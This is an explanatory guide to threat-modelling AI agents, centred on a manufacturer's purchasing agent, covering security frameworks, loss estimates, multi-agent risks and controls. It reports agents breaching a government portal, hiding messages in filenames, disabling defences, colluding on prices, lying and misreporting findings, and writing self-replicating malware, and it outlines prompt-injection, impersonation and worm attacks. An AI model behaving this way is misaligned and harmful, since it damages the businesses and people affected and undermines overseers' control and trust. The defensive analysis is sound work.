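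OpenAI and the Australian government still disagree about how serious the breach was. OpenAI says the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining this when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) appeared in late September. Neither side has found evidence that the model saw anyone's personal records.

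The manufacturer can't use these cases to estimate how often its purchasing agent will misbehave. Many involved models that OpenAI was training or testing, and the company has since blocked models from the live internet during that work. Such counts also depend heavily on the search. Anthropic found three incidents by scanning 141,000 transcripts and later admitted that it had missed a fourth, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

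But the cases do suggest paths to look for. If a supplier's website rejects the purchasing agent's login, the agent might use a colleague's password from an old email. If the factory urgently needs parts that cost €7,000, the agent might split the purchase into two orders of €3,500, each within its limit. The Medicare case also adds other people's systems, which companies rarely list as assets. If the manufacturer's agent breaks into a supplier's portal, the manufacturer will have to explain the break-in.

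### Check the paths against a published list

STRIDE helps with conventional threats, and three newer resources deal with AI systems specifically.

#### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, released a list of ten risks for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list and gives an example incident for some of the risks.

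| Risk | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Hidden text gives the agent a new goal | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | The agent does damage with a tool it may use | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent exceed its role | None named |
| Supply chain | Someone poisons a component the agent loads | GitHub MCP exploit |
| Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run hostile code | AutoGPT |
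| Memory and context poisoning | Planted information changes later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure communication between agents | Forged messages misdirect a group of agents | None named |
| Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | None named |
| Exploitation of human trust | A confident explanation gets a person to approve something harmful | None named |
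| Rogue agents | The agent conceals things or pursues its own course | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the ten risks as "not theoretical", but name incidents for only six. They give no example for either of the two risks that mainly concern groups of agents. The evidence has since improved. Help Net Security reports that OWASP's 2026 review of agent security is based on catalogued vulnerabilities, vendors' advisories and breach reports, whereas the 2025 edition described plausible threats.

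The purchasing team could go through this list in an afternoon. The four-step path above combines goal hijack with tool misuse. The split order fits under rogue agents, even though the agent was trying to keep the factory supplied.

#### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, starts instead from how the agent is built. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each. The questions below apply the framework to the purchasing agent.

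| Layer | What it contains | A question for the purchasing team |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | Could the model contain a backdoor? |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and documents the agent uses | Who can edit the price list? |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building the agent | Does it include LiteLLM? |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | Who can log in to the agent's server? |
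| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Could an intruder alter the logs? |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply to all the other layers | Could someone fool the software that checks orders? |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, applications and other agents | Is this really the supplier's agent? |

After checking each layer, the team looks for threats that span more than one. In Huang's example, an attacker gets into a running agent through the infrastructure in layer 4, plants false data in layer 2 and so corrupts the next update of the model in layer 1. The team then assesses the likelihood and impact of each threat, plans its defences, puts them in place and keeps monitoring.

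MAESTRO covers components thoroughly but is weak on prompt injection, the best-known attack. Huang's threat lists for the seven layers include goal manipulation but don't name prompt injection, which he mentions only later, under one type of conversational agent. He also doesn't test whether teams find more threats with MAESTRO than without it. The framework suits a company that builds its own agents. A company that rents an agent controls little of layers 1 and 3, so it can mostly only ask the vendor about threats there.

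#### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is MITRE's public catalogue of how attackers target AI systems. It sorts their methods by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage) and technique (how they try to achieve it). EC-Council, a security training organisation, counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 defences and 57 case studies in the catalogue.

Much of the material on agents is recent. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies to ATLAS. Users can now filter techniques by maturity, which helps a small team deal with established attacks before emerging ones.

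ATLAS is most useful to people who test defences, because they can pick a technique and try it. But it describes what adversaries do, so it offers little on an agent that splits an order or bypasses a login page on its own. For a company with one purchasing agent, OWASP's list is probably the best place to start, and ATLAS can provide tests later.

### What a score for a framework means

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, tried to measure how well such frameworks cover the threats. They wrote a long technical description of systems in which several agents work together, then had a generative AI model go through it part by part and propose threats that single AI models don't face. The model proposed about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agent systems did the first review, and the final list has 193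 main items in nine categories. The researchers scored 16 frameworks on every item on a three-point scale.

OWASP's agent security project had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office scored highest on developing and operating agents, as opposed to designing them. Across the 16 frameworks, the weakest categories were non-determinism, meaning an agent may act differently each time, with an average score of 1.231, and data leakage, with 1.340. Both scores are below 2, the minimum Nguyen and colleagues expected. Five threats had no coverage in any framework.

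The 65.3% coverage figure is easy to misread. According to the same abstract, no framework covers a majority of any single category. A framework that covered 65.3% of all the threats would have to cover a majority of at least one category, so "coverage" seems to have a different meaning in each place. The percentage may be the average score divided by the maximum of three. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, just under the expected minimum, and because the scale starts at 1, even a framework that mentioned none of the threats would get 33%.

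The scores also depend on how the researchers chose the threats. They excluded risks that existing guidance already describes for single models, so a framework could be excellent for one agent and still score badly. Several of the threats are variations on one problem, in which an approval screen hides what an agent is about to do, so a framework that ignores approval screens loses points for each of them. And since an AI model proposed the threats, the list may omit those the model tends to overlook.

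The comparison is still useful as a list of things to check by hand. For the purchasing agent, the low score for non-determinism is a reason to run each test email several times, and the low score for data leakage is a reason to check whether one supplier could get the agent to reveal another's prices.

### What the RAND and Irregular agenda asks for

In July 2026 the research institute RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, published *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda for the whole field. In it, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call for threat models that treat an agent as a possible attacker on the systems that host it. They focus mainly on agents that act for a human or AI adversary, but expect most of the work also to help against attacks that agents make without instruction.

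They want a catalogue of the ways agents could attack, including how agents differ from human intruders. For example, an agent can run thousands of probes in parallel, but it can't read a password in someone's notebook without help. They also want separate threat models for different attackers and organisations, experiments in controlled environments, and standard tests of how easily an agent can be manipulated. They think machine-learning and security specialists should do this work together, because either group alone would miss things.

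One of their reasons is research in which agents given harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities and disabled defences when they met obstacles. Telling an agent to be creative and make sure the task gets done may be enough to cause this. The research is Irregular's own, though the OpenAI cases fit it well.

#### How the experts ranked the priorities

Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of possible projects at a workshop. Rules for what agents are permitted to do came third for importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies and better sharing of information. Threat modelling of agents as attackers missed the top ten for importance but came fifth for cost-effectiveness, which Gekker and colleagues calculated as follows:

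$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

Threat modelling scored 29.1 for importance and 0.65 for cost-effectiveness, while agent permissions scored 46.0 and 0.03. Permissions scored so low on cost-effectiveness because the work is harder, more groups are already doing it, or both. The formula estimates where one more project would help the field, not what a company should do first, so the 0.03 is no reason for the manufacturer to delay restricting its agent.

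The exact order of the projects means little. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. Changing one rating from 4 to 5 therefore adds 90 points, which raises an average of 14 ratings by 6.4. Agent permissions ranked third, only 3.3 points ahead of the next project. If two participants had rated permissions 4 instead of 5, the project could have fallen almost to the bottom of the top ten.

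#### Declared interests

Irregular sells red-teaming (simulated attacks), evaluations and audits. It acknowledges in its disclosure that several recommendations match those services and could expand the market for them. Two contributors are co-founders with equity in the company, and Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another contributor, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes monitoring tools for agents. RAND had independent reviewers read these disclosures before assessing the work.

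The two priorities ranked highest for importance are mostly jobs for governments, so the ranking isn't simply marketing. But specifications for red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and that result deserves more caution. Evidence from outside the agenda, including the Medicare breach, also supports modelling agents as attackers.

### Estimate how likely an incident is

Surveys are one possible source for this estimate, but their results differ widely. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 professionals, 65% reported an incident involving AI agents. The figure was about half in a Gravitee survey and 88% of UK firms in a ServiceNow survey.

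The gap between half and 88% is probably due largely to differing definitions. "Incident" can mean a theft of customer data, an agent that deleted the wrong file, or a strange log entry that turned out to be harmless. A survey will produce a higher figure if it includes suspected incidents rather than only confirmed losses, or if it covers a longer period. The figure also depends on who answers, since a security analyst may know of events that never reached an executive.

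Sponsors affect the results in less obvious ways. Gravitee and ServiceNow sell software for managing agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance is an industry body whose members include security vendors. A company with a product to sell has reason to choose a broad definition, survey people who already worry about agents and publicise the most alarming answer, though this doesn't make the numbers false.

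Surveys of this kind count organisations, so even a perfect one would not give the manufacturer the figure it needs, which is the chance of an incident for a single agent. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of an incident in a year, a firm with 10 agents has about a 10% chance of at least one incident, and a firm with 100 agents has a 63% chance. A headline figure of 65% could therefore reflect many fairly reliable agents at each firm or a few unreliable ones.

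Detailed accounts of incidents are much scarcer. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents by Anthropic and OpenAI and two that companies shared anonymously. By comparison, 65% of 418 people is about 270. Most companies evidently don't publish their incidents, so outsiders can't check how serious they were.

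The manufacturer will get better estimates from its own data. It can count the suspicious emails that reach the agent, and send the agent harmless test emails with hidden instructions to see how many of them it follows. If it follows 5 of 100, the estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.6% to 11%.

### Estimate the loss and choose controls

Suppose the purchasing agent receives 20 hijack attempts a month, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs €3,000. The expected loss is

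$$20 \times 0.05 \times €3{,}000 = €3{,}000 \text{ a month}.$$

Because the test result is uncertain, this figure could be between about €1,000 and €6,800. A separate check that stops 90% of the successful hijacks would reduce the €3,000 to €300, so it is worth buying if it costs less than €2,700 a month.

The 90% figure depends on the check being separate from the agent. Gekker and colleagues warn against relying on one agent to review another, because agents with similar training are likely to make the same mistakes and be fooled by the same text. A reviewing agent may also misreport what it finds. Forlini reports that in October a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. Fixed rules avoid both problems. The purchasing system could reject any order from a supplier whose bank details have changed in the past month, or any order priced 10%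 or more above the last one.

A person can also do the checking, if the screen shows what the action will do. Nguyen and colleagues describe a button labelled "Update customer record" that hides a direct change to a live database. They also describe systems that approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time. An attacker could exploit this by submitting a request on a Friday evening, so systems should treat an unanswered request as a refusal.

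The calculation so far assumes that a hijacked agent places one bad order, but its permissions don't limit it to one. An agent can easily place 100 orders in an hour, which at €5,000 each would expose the company to a loss of €500,000. The table compares the controls, assuming that one hijack a month would succeed without any checks and that staff stop the agent by the end of the day.

| Control | Expected monthly loss with one €3,000 order per hijack | Expected monthly loss with 100 orders of €5,000 per hijack |
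|---|---|---|
| None | €3,000 | €500,000 |
| Limit of €2,500 per order | €2,500 | €250,000 |
| Check that stops 90% of hijacks | €300 | €50,000 |
| Total limit of €10,000 a day | €3,000 | €10,000 |
| Check and daily limit | €300 | €1,000 |

The daily limit doesn't reduce the loss from a single bad order, so a team that looks only at average losses may never think of it. But it reduces the worst case by 98%, while halving the limit per order reduces it by half. It also removes most of the benefit of splitting a large purchase into small ones, whether an attacker or the agent does the splitting. Limiting total spending is therefore more important than limiting each order. Microsoft's advice to rank AI risks by impact alone makes most sense for losses like those in the last column.

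An attacker who stays just below a daily limit of €10,000 could take almost €200,000 over 20 working days if nobody noticed, so the company needs a monthly limit too. Someone could also use up the daily allowance with junk orders and delay real ones. If five agents each have a separate €10,000 limit, they can spend €50,000 a day between them. The purchasing system should enforce one combined limit for all of them, since a hijacked agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

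### Test the model again when the agent changes

A threat model describes the agent as it was on the day of the review. A new tool, a wider permission or a new source of text can create an attack path that didn't exist before. A new version of the language model can do the same, and the vendor may install it without the manufacturer doing anything. The owner named in the inventory should know about these changes and decide whether they call for another review.

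The review can concentrate on what changed. If the manufacturer lets its agent pay deposits, for example, the hijacking paths stay the same until the last step, which is now a payment from the company's account instead of an order it could cancel. The €3,000 estimate no longer holds, and the agent may need a person's approval before paying a supplier for the first time.

The team should then resend the old test emails, several times each, along with some new ones. Old tests show whether a change has made the agent worse, but a vendor may have trained the new model to resist those exact wordings. ATLAS, which now has monthly releases, is one source of new tests. Cunningham and Dotter also describe work on ready-made attack simulations, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots.

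Small differences in the results may be due to chance. If 5 of 100 hostile emails worked before the update and 9 of 100 work after it, the team can't conclude that the agent has become easier to hijack. It should run more tests before it changes the estimate, but it can lower the daily limit in the meantime.

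## What new threats arise when agents deal with other agents?

The manufacturer can retest its purchasing agent whenever something changes, but it can't retest its suppliers' agents. Even if every company tested its own agents thoroughly, a group of agents could still do harm that none of them could do alone. Suppose the manufacturer's finance agent can read bank details and its customer-service agent can email outsiders, but neither can do both. Each has only the access it needs, so a reviewer who examined either one alone would find nothing wrong. But if the two can exchange messages, the finance agent could pass bank details to the customer-service agent, which could email them outside the company.

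Attackers have already used this gap. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers split their work into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anderson says in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic's monitoring failed when they did this.

Agents can also worsen one another's behaviour without an outsider's help. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face left messages for each other in filenames and used exploits that other agents had posted there. One agent cited its peers' actions in its written reasoning as a reason to continue. However, Anderson notes that the agents that found the messages were probably already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off monitoring and used models with weakened refusals, so the case is a poor guide to how ordinary business agents behave.

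### False identity

An agent that trades with strangers needs to know whose agent it is dealing with, and a name is weak evidence. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, a tester changed their display name on the chat service Discord to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner. In a channel the tester and agent already shared, the agent checked the account's ID and refused to cooperate, but in a different channel it accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and hand over administrator access. One case can't give a success rate, but it shows that an agent may check identity in one place and not in another.

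Agents that search for services face a similar problem. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and find tools by reading names and descriptions. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) warns that someone can register a malicious service under a name close to a well-known one.

The usual defence against one agent impersonating another is a digital signature. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes how a shared registry that links each agent to a cryptographic key would defeat an impostor. An impostor that presents the victim's identity can't produce the matching signature, and if it presents its own identity while claiming to be the victim, anyone who looks up that identity finds the impostor's entry.

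That argument assumes that nobody can steal the key, forge a signature or alter the registry. It also covers only impersonation. A supplier's agent still signs with the right key after it has been hijacked, and a dishonest supplier can register under its own name. With a signed identity, the manufacturer knows whom to hold responsible, but not whether the offer is honest.

### Authority passed along a chain

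Suppose the purchasing agent asks a freight broker's agent to arrange a delivery for up to €400, and the broker's agent passes the job to a carrier's agent. The carrier's agent has to decide whether the manufacturer, a company the carrier has never dealt with, really approved the spending. If it trusts the broker's agent without checking, it can become a confused deputy. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consider language models especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever gives them instructions.

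Reid and colleagues suggest narrowing the authority at each step and checking it again before every privileged action. The broker's agent would get permission to spend €400 on one shipment, rather than the purchasing agent's credentials, which anyone further along the chain could use to place €5,000 orders.

The €400 also has to limit what all the agents spend together, or the broker's agent could let three carriers' agents spend €400 each. The job is also difficult to cancel, because the manufacturer doesn't control the broker's and carriers' agents. They may carry on even if the manufacturer shuts down its own purchasing agent after a hijacking.

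*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests of such chains under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents pass tasks to one another. The tests included 400 ordinary runs and 500 attacks, with 100 attacks of each of five kinds: changing the text of a request, changing its protected metadata, impersonating the sender, replaying an old request and replaying an old authorisation. Repeating an attack shows whether the system responds to it consistently, but doesn't give the odds of stopping an untested attack.

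A separate experiment covers a harder case, where the attacker is an intermediary that legitimately holds the keys for signing requests and authorisations. Checking signatures can't expose this attacker, because its false requests are validly signed. The €400 limit then protects the manufacturer, provided the broker's keys can't raise it.

### Malicious instructions that spread

A prompt injection can include an instruction to pass it on to other agents. Researchers demonstrated this with Morris II, an email that caused each AI assistant processing it to leak data and forward the email to the next assistant. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes Morris II as one of the first worms (programs that copy themselves without human help) for language-model agents.

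Infection can spread between agents without them messaging each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports experiments in which it spread through shared files. After an infected file was written, it took a median of three simulation steps to infect an agent that read it.

Attempts also occur outside the laboratory. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 prompt injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One user had posted 60 duplicates. The count doesn't measure how many agents obeyed the injections.

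#### A simple model

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, for the average number of new cases that each case causes. A simple version for agents is

$$R = \text{agents contacted} \times \text{chance that each is taken over}.$$

One compromised agent leads to R others on average, which lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the total settles at

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

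| Agents contacted | Chance of takeover | R | Average result of one compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 0.8 | 5 compromised agents in all |
| 20 | 6% | 1.2 | The spread grows |
| 12 | 6% | 0.72 | 3.6 compromised agents in all |

A small change in the chance of takeover can greatly change how far an outbreak spreads when R, the average number of agents each compromised agent takes over, is near the threshold of 1. At an R of 1.2, an outbreak that starts with a single agent reaches an average total of about 32 agents after ten rounds and about 1,400 after thirty. Individual outbreaks vary widely around these averages, because about two thirds would die out by chance.

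The model assumes that every agent contacts the same number of others, that the contacts are all new and uncompromised, and that each has the same independent chance of being taken over. It also assumes that an agent passes the instruction on in only one round of contacts and that nobody intervenes.

#### Where the model goes wrong

Real networks run out of new agents to infect, which is why R (the average number of agents each infected agent goes on to infect) fell below 1 in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. The model therefore exaggerates the later stages of an outbreak.

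An average can also understate the danger, because agents rarely have the same number of contacts. If 99 agents have 15 contacts each and one has 500, the average is about 20. But at a 4% chance of takeover, the agent with 500 contacts, once compromised, would compromise 20 others by itself. In the *Share-Borne AI Virus* experiments, a few agents likewise did most of the spreading. A broker's agent that deals with hundreds of companies therefore deserves more attention than its permissions alone might justify.

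It is also doubtful that each contact would be fooled independently of the others. If all 20 run on the same language model, the same message may fool nearly all of them or none.

*AgentWorm* (2026) models agents that stay compromised and keep contacting others. Each agent has five contacts per cycle, and people clear 5% of infections per cycle. This gives a ratio of spread to recovery between 21 and 32, which would leave about 95% to 97% of agents infected in the long run. The numbers are high partly because an infection lasts about 20 cycles, and partly because the implied success rate per contact is roughly 40% to 80%. They are projections from tests of the worm rather than measurements of a real outbreak.

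The chance of takeover is thus the most important unknown, and a company can't rely on a low figure from its own tests. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites research in which attackers who adapted to 12 published defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time. It also cites an experiment in which messages between agents led to hostile code running in 58% to 90% of trials. At 58%, two contacts would push R above 1, so cutting contacts from 20 to 12 would achieve little.

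Restricting what agents can pass on helps more against an attack that strong. A purchasing agent that can send only a part number, a quantity and a price has little room to forward a hidden instruction. Many designs lack such a restriction. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that 10 of 15 academic trading systems passed free text between agents. Anderson cites a more encouraging 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of bad ideas and behaviour between agents is easy to mitigate at present.

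### Collusion

The manufacturer's agent gets quotes from several sellers' agents because it expects them to compete. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of that expectation. Three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale prices, and each had to maximise its own profit. In theory, sellers in this position undercut one another until their profit nearly disappears.

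When the selling agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Reading the agents' messages would catch the agreement made in the private channel, but not the price matching through the public list, which involved no messages.

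This was a simulation with a handful of Claude agents, and real sellers have different costs, models and instructions. But there is evidence of something similar in a real market. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms (not language models). In local markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate.

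An increase like that can be hard for a buyer to detect. Suppose a part sells for €100, of which €10 is the seller's margin. A 36% higher margin would raise the price to €103.60. The manufacturer's rule against any order priced 10% or more above the last one wouldn't stop it, and if all the sellers raise their prices together, comparing quotes won't reveal it either. To detect it, the buyer would need a benchmark from outside the market, such as an estimate of what the part costs to make.

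Collusion also doesn't fit easily into the four kinds of threat. Sellers may never have asked their agents to collude, but they profit when the agents do, so they have little reason to look for it.

### Manipulated offers and reputations

Sellers can also compete by deceiving the buyer's agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues, uses a simulated restaurant market to study three ways to do this: psychological persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection. Only prompt injection clearly counts as hacking. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would miss a false claim that a supplier holds a safety certificate.

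Even a simple lie can pay. In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), sellers' agents have to maximise profit and may advertise any quality, whatever they deliver. Prices depend on the advertised quality. A seller that delivers a low-quality item at the high-quality price gains an extra

$$(p_H - c_L) - (p_H - c_H) = c_H - c_L,$$

where $p_H$ is the high-quality price and $c_H$ and $c_L$ are the costs of making each item. If a good part costs €60 to make and a poor one €40, each lie is worth €20. A bad reputation deters the seller only if it costs more than that in future sales.

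A seller can get around this by behaving well on small orders and cheating on a large one, or by starting again under a new identity. It could also create agents to give it good ratings. If a seller has ten honest ratings that average 3 out of 5, adding 40 agents that each give it a 5 would raise its average to 4.6. Reputation scores therefore depend on an identity system that makes new identities expensive.

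Some models are better than others at noticing lies. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could find the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable. As Anthropic raised that rate, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at around 85% accuracy, while Sonnet models fell to 62%. A real supplier would be harder to catch than this scripted source, because it could save its lies for the decisions that matter most.

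Training an agent to resist hostile agents can also make it a worse trading partner. Anderson reports that after Anthropic added training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated business competition. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model.

### Failures without an attacker

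Groups of agents can do a lot of damage by accident. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which an agent invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

Asking several agents to vote is a weak safeguard against such errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

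#### Leaving safety to someone else

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and treating 27 of them already brings the average to $1,445. The experiment therefore measured how much safety the agents gave up to reduce cost.

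With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On another task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and was 12 to 17 points for the other models. A team that does well on one task may therefore do badly on another.

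The main explanation seems to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but explained the news results less well.

Reviews and a group chat didn't reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead. The safety lead was a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file.

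Srinivasan and colleagues studied cooperative Claude agents with a shared goal and no attacker, so their results don't show how often a team would fall for a hostile message. Agents that check only their own part could plausibly also miss an attack spread over several parts, but that would need testing. The safety lead, meant as a remedy, could itself become a target, because an attacker who hijacked it could change every file.

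#### Competing for a shared resource

Agents with different owners have a further problem when their users need something from the same limited resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in 77 scenarios, in which either one agent served all the users or each user had a separate agent. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could send each other messages.

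| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible result | 64% | 30% |
| Time before a software release | Share of the best possible result | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient seen and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings. The single agent fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

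An agent often completed the order before receiving the others' messages. When the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read them, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without this change. At the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could already share information through patient notes.

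These scenarios had no attacker either, though Paliskara and colleagues designed them so that users' requests would conflict. They show how fragile a shared system can be even without an attack. They also suggest that false messages will be a poor sign of hijacking, because agents that haven't been hijacked send them too. According to an AI judge that the researchers didn't check against human judgments, agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the personal-assistant runs with Claude models. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run.

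Anthropic found more extreme behaviour when it had three agents translate the same program into three different languages without telling them about each other. The agents locked one another's accounts and wrote self-replicating malware to protect their work. A security team that found this code would reasonably suspect an intruder. The outcome depended heavily on the model. Agents running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

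#### Too many agents making the same choice

Agents built on the same model tend to respond alike, so together they can overwhelm a resource that would cope with more varied users. In one of Anthropic's tests, agents sharing a job queue sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that giving each agent a different number partly remedies this underuse. Groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete. With a model called Sol, they completed 6.00 on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The different numbers apparently gave the agents a reason to make different choices. The remedy also worked for Gemini, but not for Haiku, which made the same choice every time.

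Without help, people seem to vary more than agents. In the driving experiments in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 129 of 240 people averaged under 60 minutes, and no agent did. For the manufacturer, the danger might be a rumour of a parts shortage. If hundreds of purchasing agents read it and order early, they could cause the shortage themselves.

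### How far agent economies exist

Most of this evidence comes from simulations because large agent economies are still rare. Reid and colleagues spoke to a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected several agents to work together. When agents did deal with outsiders, the outsiders were usually people. For example, Pactum's agents negotiate with human suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for companies including DHL, mostly with human carriers.

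Automated systems trade with each other in online advertising, electricity and retail pricing. Many are specialised programs rather than language-model agents, so they can't follow instructions hidden in an email, but they can still drive up prices.

A company may also be dealing with agents without knowing it. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents have started using customer-service systems. A supplier might connect an agent to its mailbox without telling the manufacturer.

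The protocols that connect agents are developing faster than the markets. Early versions of MCP had no authentication. A later version added it, but *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* still criticises the protocol's permissions as too coarse. ACP, another communication protocol, supports signed descriptions of agents. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) credits these with substantially reducing impersonation, but they are optional, so a buyer can't assume that a seller uses them.

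Payment systems for AI agents are now in commercial use. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cardholders. It lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank recognise that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched comparable services over the same period. Recognising an agent helps with disputes and fraud checks, but a hijacked agent with a valid card would still look like a legitimate one.

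### What one company can control

Suppose the manufacturer now lets its purchasing agent buy from any of 50 sellers' agents. The manufacturer can still decide what its own agent reads, spends and sends, but it can't inspect the sellers' agents, stop them or see their logs. The table divides the work accordingly.

| Problem | What the manufacturer can do alone | What needs shared rules |
|---|---|---|
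| False identity | Limit which sellers its agent may deal with | A registry that links each agent to a responsible owner |
| Delegated authority | Give each task a small limit and an expiry date | Sellers' systems that check the limit and obey a cancellation |
| Spreading instructions | Restrict contacts and free text | Prompt warnings when another company's agent is compromised |
| Collusion | Compare quotes with prices from outside the market | An operator or regulator that can see all the sellers' prices |
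| False reputations | Start with small orders | Identities that are expensive to replace |
| Wrong payments | Cap spending and delay large payments | A way to hold or reverse a payment |

The table omits liability because one company can do so little about it alone. Reid and colleagues describe a coffee order with quantity 18 and delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Neither agent has malfunctioned, and each company's logs support its own reading. Unless the companies agreed beforehand on what the fields mean and who pays for a misunderstanding, the logs won't settle the dispute.

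However, the manufacturer can choose where its agent trades. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no common authority. A marketplace that verifies sellers, holds payments until delivery and has a dispute procedure would supply several of the shared rules. But the manufacturer would then depend on the marketplace's operator, whose systems could fail or come under attack.

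Reid and colleagues recommend treating every unknown agent in an open environment as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems. The manufacturer could still benefit from an open market by letting its agent collect quotes there in a fixed format and having a person check each new seller before the first order.

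## Which protections does an organisation need first?

CISA's November 2026 alert lists five ways to reduce exposure to agent-driven attacks: fewer internet-facing systems, prompt patching, phishing-resistant sign-in, least privilege and network separation. The table adds five controls for organisations that run their own agents.

| Order | Protection | Threats it addresses | How new it is |
|---|---|---|---|
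| 1 | Fewer internet-facing systems | Attacking agents | Ordinary security |
| 2 | Phishing-resistant sign-in | Attacking agents | Ordinary security |
| 3 | Fast patching | Attacking agents | Ordinary security, done faster |
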